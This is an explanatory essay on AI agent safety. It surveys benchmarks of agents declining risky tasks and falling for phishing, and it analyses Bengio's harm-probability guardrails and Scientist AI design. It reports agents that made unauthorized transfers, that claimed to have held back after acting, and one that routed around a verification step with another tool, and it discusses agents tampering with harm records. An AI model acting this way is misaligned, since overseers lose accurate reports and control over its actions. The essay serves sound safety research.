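When an agent can send money or delete files, its errors may do harm that can't be undone. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The two tasks in a pair differ in one detail. In one pair, the agent has to confirm that a document is the approved 2024 version and then write a briefing from it. In the first task, the records agree, so the agent should finish. In the second, the file is marked 2024 but the official register lists 2025, so the agent should stop and report the conflict.

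The pairs are necessary because an agent that refuses everything would get a perfect score on a test of only tasks it should refuse. Here an agent earns credit only if it finishes one task and declines the other, so an agent that always refuses or always acts scores 0%. An agent that ignored the details and acted at random with probability p would get both tasks right with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25%.

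Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score, with 59.5% of pairs correct, and Claude Opus 4.7 had 59.4%. On average, the models correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks they should finish but only 59.1% of those they should decline. They were no better at declining tasks that would change something, such as sending a payment, than tasks that only required a report.

Models that were good at finishing tasks weren't reliably good at declining them. Across 136 combinations of model and type of task, the correlation between the two was −0.25. Within each model, the correlation across pairs of tasks averaged −0.10, so knowing that a model had finished one task correctly barely helped predict whether it would decline the other. A more cautious agent will decline more tasks of both kinds, so some negative correlation is to be expected, and the results don't show that greater ability makes agents reckless. They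 do suggest that training an agent to finish more tasks won't by itself teach it when to decline one.

When the models should have declined, they did so properly 59.9% of the time. In 17.8% of cases, they did no harm but failed to say that they had declined. In 19.7% they took the action, and in another 2.6% they took it and then claimed they hadn't. Seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 made unauthorized $500 transfers after acknowledging that the tool needed to verify the transfers was missing.

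The study didn't measure confidence, so it can't show how often the agents acted against their own estimates. But some failures weren't due to missing information. In tasks where the reason to stop emerged only during the work, the agent had already received that reason from a tool in 74% of the failures. Language models wrote the tasks and judged the agents' final messages, and each agent attempted each task only once. Three people who reviewed 100 pairs each considered at least 94% of them well designed.

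### Agents that read fraudulent email

Agents can fall for email scams even when the underlying model is able to recognize them. In February 2026, 1Password, which sells a password manager, released a benchmark that gives agents access to tools such as email, a web browser and stored passwords. One of its executives told Help Net Security, in *1Password open sources a benchmark to stop AI agents from leaking credentials*, that every frontier model can identify a phishing page when asked. The same models could still carry out the scam when acting as agents. 1Password reports safety scores from 35% to 92%, and every model had at least one critical failure, such as leaking a password. Giving the models a 1,200-word security guide reduced total critical failures from 65 to 2. The company has a commercial interest in this problem, and it measured the guide's effect on its own benchmark.

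Old test emails can make an agent look safer than it is. In *AgentPhishing*, Tan, Li and Zhao (2026) tested six agents on phishing emails from public collections, and the agents handled every email safely. When the researchers used new emails adapted to each agent, four of the six did much worse. They then tested nine other agents on emails designed to work on agents in general. Four of the nine handled fewer than 10% of these emails safely and complied with more than 45%.

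The researchers scored detection and compliance separately. They counted an email as detected if the agent reported, archived or ignored it, or unsubscribed. They counted the agent as complying if it clicked a link, provided information or drafted an unsafe reply. Some agents failed to detect many of the adapted emails but complied with far fewer, so a detection score alone doesn't measure how much harm an agent would do. Both scores are based on actions, so the study doesn't show what the agents believed. The researchers also used small batches of invented emails and didn't carry out the actions the agents chose.

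An agent's instructions can matter as much as the choice of model. In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, Litvak (2026) ran 220,000 tests with 11 models and 10 system prompts (an agent's standing instructions). GPT-4o mini let through less than 1% of phishing emails under a prompt that stressed security and 97% under one that stressed efficiency. Caution also led models to block more genuine emails. The same instruction raised the share blocked by 2.6 percentage points in one model and by 65 points in another.

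The best prompts told models to look for particular clues. One caught 93.7% of the phishing emails and blocked only 3.8% of the genuine ones. But when an attacker could make the main clue look right, prompts of this kind missed up to half of the phishing emails they would otherwise have caught. Suppose that 10% of the payment requests the email assistant receives are fraudulent, and that its only check is the prompt that caught 93.7%. A request that passes has a 99.3% chance of being genuine, just above the 99% needed to pay it. If the prompt catches only half as many frauds, the chance falls to 94%, and paying loses about $480 on average.

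Litvak's genuine emails were also unusually easy to recognize, because 98.4% of them linked to the sender's own domain. Litvak concludes that agents probably need outside information, such as a domain's registration date. The phone call to the supplier gives the email assistant outside information of this kind.

### Connecting beliefs to actions

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested whether ten models would abstain more often when the penalty for an error was higher. A correct answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0, and an error lost a stated number of points, up to 100. The models abstained about equally often whatever the penalty, even when the prompt told them to use their confidence to decide. A developer can instead have code apply the confidence threshold, as suggested earlier.

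The researchers then ignored the models' own decisions and accepted an answer only if the model's stated confidence met the threshold for that penalty. This improved every model's score. On a set of very hard questions with penalties of at least 10, GPT-5 mini's score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. But all ten models still scored below 0, the score for always abstaining. Their stated confidence was much too high, so the threshold let through many answers that it should have blocked. The probabilities still have to be recalibrated before the threshold is applied.

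The code must also control the action itself. If the assistant can pay invoices directly, it can pay them without checking the threshold. In one of the *AgentAbstain* tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 avoided a required verification step by using a different tool. It is safer to give the payment tool only to the controller and let the model submit a request.

Aggarwal's results suggest letting the model reason before it has to answer in a fixed format. The controller can first prompt it for a free-form assessment, including whether any available check could settle the question, and then prompt it again for the probability in a form that code can read. This takes more computation than a single prompt.

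Tests should then cover the whole agent, with the same prompt, tools and output format it will use at work. For the email assistant, a tester could prepare pairs of invoices that differ in one important detail, such as whether the bank account matches the supplier's records. The tester could also add impressive but irrelevant attachments to some invoices and check that the assistant's decisions don't change. The log should record every tool the assistant used, as well as its probabilities. The assistant's final message isn't enough, because some agents in *AgentAbstain* claimed to have held back after they had already acted.

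## Using probabilities of harm to block dangerous actions

The email assistant's engineers can correct it after a fraud, because the company loses some money and the log records the error. Other actions could do so much harm that correcting the AI afterwards would be too late. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* (2024), the computer scientist and Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio describes confidently wrong predictions of harm as unacceptable from a very capable AI. He has since worked on a remedy in which a separate predictor estimates how likely each action proposed by an AI agent is to cause harm, and a *guardrail* blocks the action if the probability is too high.

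### A cautious estimate of harm

Suppose an agent that maintains a company's servers proposes to install an update. The predictor has two theories of how the servers work. Under the first, which has a posterior of 0.9, the update has a 0.1% chance of causing an outage. Under the second, which has a posterior of 0.1, the chance is 30%. The average, weighted by the posteriors, is 3.1%. If the second theory is true, that is about a tenth of the true probability.

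Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. Averaging is like voting, so the majority can outvote that member. The highest estimate on the committee can never be lower than the right member's, but a large committee will nearly always include someone who predicts disaster. They therefore look for a theory that is both alarming and plausible. For an action x and data D, they choose the theory τ with the largest value of

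P(τ | D) × P(harm | x, τ, D),

and use that theory's probability of harm. For the update, the two products are 0.0009 and 0.03, so the cautious figure is 30%. A third theory that predicted a certain outage but had a posterior of only 0.001 wouldn't change this, because its product would be 0.001.

### When the cautious figure is a safe limit

The first result assumes that the observations are independent and come from one unchanging process, like tosses of the same coin. It also assumes that the predictor's list includes the true theory τ*, with a prior above zero. Then, with probability 1, there is a point after which

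P(harm | x, τ*, D) ≤ P(harm | x, τ̃, D),

where τ̃ is the cautious theory. The proof is short. With enough data, the true theory has the highest posterior. The cautious theory has at least as large a product as the true one, so if its posterior is no higher, its probability of harm can't be lower.

The result doesn't establish how much data is enough. Suppose the company tries the update on spare servers, where the chance of an outage is the same. After nine trials without an outage, the cautious figure is still 30%. After a tenth, it drops to 0.1%, because the second theory's posterior has fallen to 0.3% and its product is now the smaller one. The cautious figure is then lower than the average, which is 0.19%. If the second theory is true, ten trials without an outage would happen about 3% of the time, and the guardrail would then badly underestimate the risk until more data arrived.

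The predictor also needs the true theory on its list, for the same reason that the email assistant needed to know about hijacked mailboxes. Suppose a coin is fair, but the predictor's only two theories are that it lands heads 60% of the time and that it lands heads 40% of the time. Bengio and colleagues show that the posterior then swings forever between near-certainty in one false theory and near-certainty in the other.

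An agent's actions affect what it sees next, so its observations usually aren't independent, and the true theory may never reach the highest posterior. However, for any δ between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior. Because the true theory generates the data, one divided by its posterior doesn't rise on average, so this number is unlikely ever to become much larger than it was at the start. Similarly, a gambler who plays fair games without borrowing has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20.

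This leads to a second rule, in which the guardrail ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and the theories ranked above it. The guardrail then uses the highest probability of harm given by any theory it kept. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm doesn't exceed this figure at any step.

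In the server example, we can treat 0.9 and 0.1 as the priors before the trials. To be 95% sure that the guardrail keeps the second theory if it is true, we need an α just below 0.005. The guardrail then keeps that theory through eight successful trials and drops it after the ninth. If the theory is true, nine successes in a row happen 4% of the time, which is within the 5% allowed.

α is hard to set because it depends on the prior of a theory nobody has identified. This is manageable with two theories. But if priors shrink with the length of a theory, as in Bengio's later work, a theory that takes 100 bits to state has a prior of around 1 in 10³⁰. The guardrail would have to consider theories that predict harm and have even smaller posteriors, so it might block almost everything.

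An agent could also falsify the records from which the predictor learns about harm. While the records are accurate, they fit "harm occurred" and "someone recorded harm" equally well. Once the agent tampers with them, they tend to fit the second interpretation better. With a small enough α, the guardrail is likely to keep both interpretations until the agent first tries to tamper, so it can block that attempt, provided the true theory counts tampering as harm.

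### How much useful action each rule blocks

If the company accepts up to a 5% chance of an outage, the averaging rule allows the update and the cautious rule blocks it. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 such proposals in unrelated situations and the posteriors are accurate. The averaging rule allows them all, which leads to about 31 outages and 969 successful updates. The cautious rule blocks them all, which prevents the outages but also the successful updates. Blocking them all is worthwhile only if an outage does more than about 31 times as much harm as a successful update does good.

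Even then, the company doesn't need the cautious rule, because lowering the threshold for the average to 3% would block the same updates. The cautious rule is useful when the company doubts its posteriors or wants protection in case the unlikely theory is true. Trials on spare servers are better than either rule alone, because they can show which theory is right.

Bengio and colleagues tested the rules in a simulated game. On each of up to 25 turns, an agent chose one of ten options whose rewards depended on a hidden list of ten zeros and ones. To imitate a conflict between profit and safety, the game "exploded" and ended if a reward was too high. The predictor started with equal probabilities for all 1,024 possible lists. The researchers ran 10,000 games for various guardrails and thresholds.

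The averaging guardrail allowed no explosions at low thresholds but many at higher ones. When α was close to zero, the cautious guardrail blocked almost every action, so the agent caused few explosions and earned little reward. The guarantee requires an α in that range. With 1,024 equally likely lists, 90% assurance requires an α below about 0.0001. With moderate values of α, the cautious guardrail was sometimes better than the averaging one and sometimes worse. With large values, it usually underestimated the danger of actions with a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

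The game favored averaging because the predictor's prior exactly matched the probabilities used to draw the hidden lists. The cautious rule might have done better with a wrong prior, but the game didn't test this. Risk can also build up over a game even when the risk of each action is limited. With a threshold of 10%, even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions. If every action carried a 10% risk, 93% of games would end in an explosion within 25 turns.

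### The Scientist AI design

A guardrail needs a predictor that estimates what is likely to happen, and language models are not trained to do that. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Bengio and a larger group, proposes an alternative called Scientist AI. One part generates theories that explain the data. Another answers questions by averaging the theories' predictions, weighted by each theory's posterior probability. A theory's prior probability halves with each extra bit needed to state it, so simpler theories start out more probable.

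The group argues that an AI must have intelligence, ways to affect the world, and goals before it can escape human control. Scientist AI would be intelligent, but it would only report probabilities and would have no goals. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio compares it to a psychologist who can study a sociopath without acting like one.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues develop the idea formally in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, released in July 2026. The design begins by rewriting most of the training text as records that someone made a claim, with the source and date. For example, the data would record that the Flat Earth Society said in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements go in as facts.

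The predictor then has to explain why people made these claims, which includes considering whether each claim is true. A single fact can explain claims by many people in many languages, so the researchers expect true statements to provide the simplest explanations. A user can then ask for the probability that a claim is true, instead of the probability that somebody would make it.

Training moves the predictor towards the Bayesian posterior given a fixed dataset, and never rewards it for what happens after someone hears its answers. If it did, the predictor might learn, for instance, to forecast a bank's collapse because the forecast would cause a run on the bank and come true. Developers also can't choose between versions of the predictor by how accurate their predictions proved in use. They can add those outcomes to the data for a later training run, but only as more observations for the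 predictor to explain.

Some predictions have several answers that would come true if announced. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, gives the example of a startup whose investors will read the forecast. Announcing a 10%, 80% or 90% chance of success would make that number correct, so a predictor that picks one influences the company's future. In the LawZero design, separate code chooses among these answers by a rule people can audit, such as preferring the one with the lowest risk of harm. Heitzig proposes reporting a range instead, which is 10% to 90% in one version. When the forecast is a probability of harm, a guardrail could use the top of the range to decide whether to act, abstain or defer. This would bring back the caution of the 2024 rules, and probably some of their excessive blocking.

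### The guardrail

Before releasing an answer, the guardrail asks the predictor how likely harm is if the system releases it and if the system withholds it. It then calculates

increase = ln(odds of harm if released) − ln(odds of harm if withheld)

and withholds the answer if the increase reaches a threshold. The same comparison can apply to an action proposed by another AI. The predictor's probabilities are averages over theories, so this guardrail follows the averaging rule, and the 2024 guarantees don't carry over to it.

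Because the formula compares odds, it gives the same result for very different changes in probability. The increase is 1.1 whether the chance of harm rises from 50% to 75% or from one in a million to three in a million. Treating these changes alike may be reasonable for a catastrophe, but a guardrail against minor harms would block many useful answers. The formula also assumes that withholding an answer is safe. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a separate analysis is needed when doing nothing is risky, as it can be in medicine.

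### From honest prediction to safety

If training ended with exactly the Bayesian posterior, the predictor would have no goals of its own to pursue. Real training stops earlier, and the worry is that it might produce a predictor that systematically hides certain dangers. The main theorem limits the probability of this. It calls a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount, compared with never answering. At every stage of training,

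P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R.

R is defined over a huge number of randomly initialized predictors, grouped by how far their answers are from the posterior overall. It is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training raises that share within a group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that the trained predictor is dangerous would be at most one in a million. The proof only averages over the groups, so the bound's usefulness depends almost entirely on whether R and C are actually small.

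Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, a mental-health chatbot gradually harms 100 users. To allow this, its guardrail would have to misjudge perhaps 100 important messages to each user, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, only 1 predictor in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make them all.

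The paper presents this number as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But a single flaw can cause many errors. If 1% of predictors treated flattery as harmless, and the chatbot caused harm through flattery, the same 1% might make all 10,000 errors. According to the paper's appendix, its estimate of R weakens if the training objective barely penalizes the harmful errors. The coordination argument is therefore most convincing for harms that require many unrelated mistakes.

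The argument for a small C is that training never rewards a predictor for causing harm, so it could favor dangerous predictors only by accident. This removes one reason to expect them but doesn't give a value for C. In practice, nobody can calculate R or C directly. The researchers suggest training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar overall accuracy. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

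The argument also requires that the posterior itself remain safe behind the guardrail over a long period. Suppose each answer raises the log-odds of harm by 0.01, well below the threshold. After 500 answers, a risk of 1 in 10,000 would grow to about 1.5%. If that exceeded the set limit, even a perfectly accurate predictor would count as dangerous. The researchers propose giving the system a total risk budget, but leave the details to future work.

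### Honest mistakes

The theorem doesn't cover errors caused by too little data or computation. It also measures danger using the posterior's own probabilities. If the data contain no evidence that a new chemical is toxic, the posterior may assign a low probability to harm, and a predictor that matches it will count as safe. Bengio and colleagues explicitly treat whether the posterior reflects the relevant hazards as a separate question.

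They reply that an honest predictor should be uncertain when evidence is weak, and that the guardrail can use a strict threshold and abstain when uncertainty is high. This helps only with hazards that at least one leading theory predicts. Calibration tests can't rule out the hazards that all of these theories miss, because confirming that a risk is below one in a million would take about three million cases without harm.

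### Whether anyone can build the predictor

The paper gives only a list of requirements for converting text into claims and facts. It will often be unclear whether something should count as a claim or a fact. A table of measurements in a journal could be entered as fact, but the scientist may have invented the numbers. The researchers would record doubtful items as claims, check data quality and have the predictor express more uncertainty. But if nearly everything is a claim, the predictor has few confirmed facts from which to learn what "true" means. The researchers answer that the predictor gets practice by considering whether each claim is true, and that the same truth must fit paraphrases, translations and measurements. They list this as an assumption to test, for example by comparing answers about X with answers about whether someone said X.

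A popular myth is hard to assess because many people might repeat it either because it is true or because they are copying one another. Records of sources and dates may help the predictor tell these explanations apart, but the result still depends on the prior, which depends on the language used to state theories. If a theory that predicts harm takes ten more bits to state in one language than in another, its prior is about 1,000 times lower in the first language. *Probabilistic Methods*, a list of open problems from the British government's AI Security Institute, includes the choice of this language. Bengio and colleagues want a broad prior that treats theories neutrally, and they argue that a language as general as computer code can express any known scientific theory. They expect data to correct the prior, but there may be little data on rare harms.

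Calculating the posterior exactly is infeasible, so a neural network has to approximate it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* reports that researchers had tried the proposed methods only on short theories in narrow fields, with networks much smaller than frontier models. UK AISI adds that there is no known efficient way to measure how close such a network comes to its target. The researchers recommend safety margins that allow for this error, but choosing a margin requires estimating the error, and they leave a method for doing that to future work.

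The 2026 paper contains no experiments. The simulated game from 2024 tested guardrails, but its predictor could calculate the posterior over 1,024 possibilities and didn't have to learn from text. The test supports the idea of blocking actions by probability, but gives little evidence that a Scientist AI would make accurate or honest predictions about the real world. The short-term plan from 2025 is to fine-tune an existing frontier model as a guardrail. Such a model could be tested much sooner, but it would already have been trained on ordinary text and might keep the tendencies that the new training is meant to avoid.

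### Accurate predictions in a harmful system

Even if a predictor has no goals, a user could repeatedly ask it what an agent would do to reach some goal and then carry out the answers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes this risk and proposes that another copy of Scientist AI check the questions and answers for danger. It adds that technical measures aren't enough without laws and international agreements. The 2026 theorem doesn't cover deliberate misuse or the safety of agents built around the predictor.

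The designers must also define harm. Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition that withstands an AI's attempts to exploit it would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. Their theorem doesn't need a perfect definition, because it applies to whatever harm the designers specify. But a guardrail in use is harder to get right, because an agent could search for damaging actions that the definition omits.

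The agent could also search for actions whose danger the predictor underestimates. The 2024 paper lists this as an open problem, and the 2025 design requires the guardrail, a Scientist AI, to be at least as capable as the AI it checks. The predictor might also have knowledge of a danger that it can't express. Bengio argues in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that such a system may withhold knowledge but won't lie, so people can trust its confident answers. If so, a guardrail that allows only actions it is confident are safe would block the dangerous actions, along with some useful ones. *AI Safety* (2026) treats the predictor as one of several safeguards, which is more cautious while Bengio's claim remains untested.
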